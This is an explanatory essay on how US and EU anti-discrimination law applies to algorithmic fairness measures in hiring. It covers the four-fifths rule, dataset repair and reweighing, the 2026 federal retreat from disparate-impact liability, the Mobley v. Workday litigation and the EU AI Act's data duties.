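EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The ban on direct racial discrimination has only narrow exceptions.

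In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied these definitions to a case that resembles the use of postcodes. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at least six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district where it suspected tampering, but at about head height elsewhere. The court said this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnicity, even though the policy affected everyone in the district and the shopkeeper who complained was not Roma. If the company had other reasons, the policy could still be indirect discrimination.

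### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step of a disparate impact case, as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For the hiring model, the ratio is 20/50 = 0.4. The employer would have to accept 40 percent of group B to reach 0.8.

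Comparing rejection rates instead of acceptance rates can give a very different picture. Suppose an employer accepts 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another. The ratio of 0.92 passes easily, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. The rule is also unreliable for small numbers, so the agencies may disregard a low ratio based on a few people. They may also act on a ratio that passes if the gap is statistically and practically significant.

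EU law has no fixed cut-off. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected people from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

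### Why no fairness measure matches the law

| Legal test | Closest measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment or direct discrimination | Fairness through unawareness | The reason for the decision, such as choosing a postcode in order to exclude a group |
| Disparate impact or indirect discrimination | Demographic parity | The employer's justification and the available alternatives |
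| Four-fifths rule | Demographic parity with a tolerance | Sample size and statistical significance |

An employer can satisfy demographic parity and still lose a disparate impact case. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the state could not use these final promotion rates as a defense against claims by Black candidates whom the test had eliminated.

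Discrimination law has no specific test for equalized odds or calibration. An employer might cite them in its defense as evidence that a model predicts job performance equally well for all groups, but that evidence doesn't decide the case.

### Keeping a gap or having to justify it

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to connect fairness measures with EU law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They call a measure bias-preserving if a model that copied every label in its data perfectly would always satisfy it, as with equalized odds. They call demographic parity bias-transforming, because a perfect copy fails it whenever base rates differ between groups. An organization that uses a bias-transforming measure can't just accept the gap between groups in its data, and has to decide which inequalities it is willing to keep.

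On one reading, EU equality law aims at substantive equality, which means removing the conditions that hold groups back as well as treating everyone alike. Existing inequality is then not a neutral starting point, so an organization that uses a bias-preserving fairness measure for decisions covered by this law should have to justify the inequalities that the measure preserves.

They recommend gathering evidence with conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones. In the hiring round, group B makes up 62 percent of the rejected applicants and 29 percent of the accepted ones. The next step is to repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. If the model accepted everyone who passed a skills test and rejected everyone who failed, the disparity disappears among people with the same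 test result. A judge would still have to decide whether the test was a legitimate basis for comparison.

The argument is persuasive where past discrimination produced the labels, but less so where the labels record something that ought to affect the decision. If a hospital used a perfect model of illness to allocate care, a sicker group would get more of it, and it seems odd to call that preserving bias. Calling a measure "bias-preserving" therefore shouldn't count against it until someone has asked what the data record.

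### Is repairing the data itself discrimination?

Most methods of dataset repair use race or sex to change the data. The clearest legal obstacle to this in the United States is the 1991 law that ended the Employment Service's ranking of job seekers within ethnic groups. It bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race or sex. Feldman and colleagues' method changes each new applicant's values according to their group. If a court treats a hiring model as an employment test, both this method and separate thresholds for each group look very much like what Congress banned.

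Reweighing is harder to classify, because the finished model doesn't need to know anyone's group. The argument against it is that the employer still acts because of race when it gives qualified people from group B more weight than those from group A in order to change who gets hired. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better. The Supreme Court found disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case.

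One reply is that the firefighters in *Ricci* had already taken the exam. The court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Developers adjust training data before the model scores any applicant, so no applicant has a result to lose. The legal scholar Pauline Kim similarly argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that designers choose among many possible models, and that no applicant is entitled to the one that would have favored them.

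Another reply is based on the statute, which makes employers liable if they refuse an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Congress must therefore have expected that employers could lawfully adopt such an alternative, and they can't look for one without comparing results by group.

A third reply is that correcting an error isn't a preference. If supervisors wrongly rated half of the capable women as incapable, fixing those ratings gives those women only what accurate ratings would have given them. This is the strongest reply, but it doesn't cover reweighing in general, because the formula equalizes base rates whether or not they are wrong. Reweighing can also hurt members of the group it is meant to help, such as the group B applicants who lived in the north of the city.

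Changing what a model predicts is easier to defend. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the prediction target from health care costs to illness, they used race to discover the problem, but the new label was defined the same way for every patient and had a medical justification. An employer that replaced biased supervisor ratings with work samples could make a similar case.

### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

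On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes.

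The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its memorandum of June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers toward racial quotas. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It would make each of the three steps harder for workers:

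- They must prove that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
- The employer needs only a rational business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job related.
- Any alternative must work just as well, including on cost.

Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose hiring software has an adverse impact is expected to show that the software predicts or measures job performance. Under the memorandum's presumption, the applicants would instead have to show that the software had no plausible connection to the job.

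The memorandum identifies a real problem, because an employer that fears a lawsuit can avoid one most cheaply by hiring to match a ratio. But it requires likely intent to discriminate, which is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite findings that the company had no such intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect.

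The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and workers can still bring disparate impact cases themselves unless the courts decide otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memorandum makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. If they stop, they may miss a gap between groups that a private plaintiff later finds.

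The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. It sent the proposal to the White House for review in the fall of 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's published agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review reports that, according to the EEOC, the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

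### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched private case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and may reproduce those employers' biases, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Workday denies this and says its customers control who gets rejected.

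Judge Rita Lin had earlier dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. On June 22, 2026, she ruled on several additions to the case, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She allowed claims under California's employment law, even for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, the company can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She also allowed a disability claim based on proxies, such as periods of medical leave. She dismissed a claim by an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She has not yet considered whether the software discriminates.

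Proving that will be difficult. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because she found that attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. In November, Workday asked Lin to refuse to let applicants sue as a group, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined an age discrimination claim. It argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Leaving a protected attribute out of the records can therefore make discrimination harder to prove without making it less likely.

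Workday also pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, because rejection is the usual result with or without AI. In 2024, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and received about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Showing a disparate impact would require comparing rejection rates between groups. Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027. The federal memorandum doesn't address the age claims, which rest on a separate law.

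### Data duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, among others, as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a threshold.

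A developer can't check for ethnic bias without some information about ethnicity. EU data protection law treats this information as sensitive, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. As first adopted, Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access, avoid sharing the data with other organizations, and delete the data once they had corrected the bias.

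The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, extends this permission beyond the developers of high-risk systems. The European Commission had also wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on the stricter wording. The amendment postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

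A developer allowed to use ethnicity to find and correct bias is not thereby allowed to favor an ethnic group, because the equality directives still apply. The Court of Justice has allowed preferences only within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically favored equally qualified women where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers still had to consider each male candidate's circumstances. Both cases concerned sex, and neither involved training data. A developer that corrects proven errors in its labels has a good argument that it is giving no preference, but one that raises a group's base rate by formula may have to defend the result as positive action.
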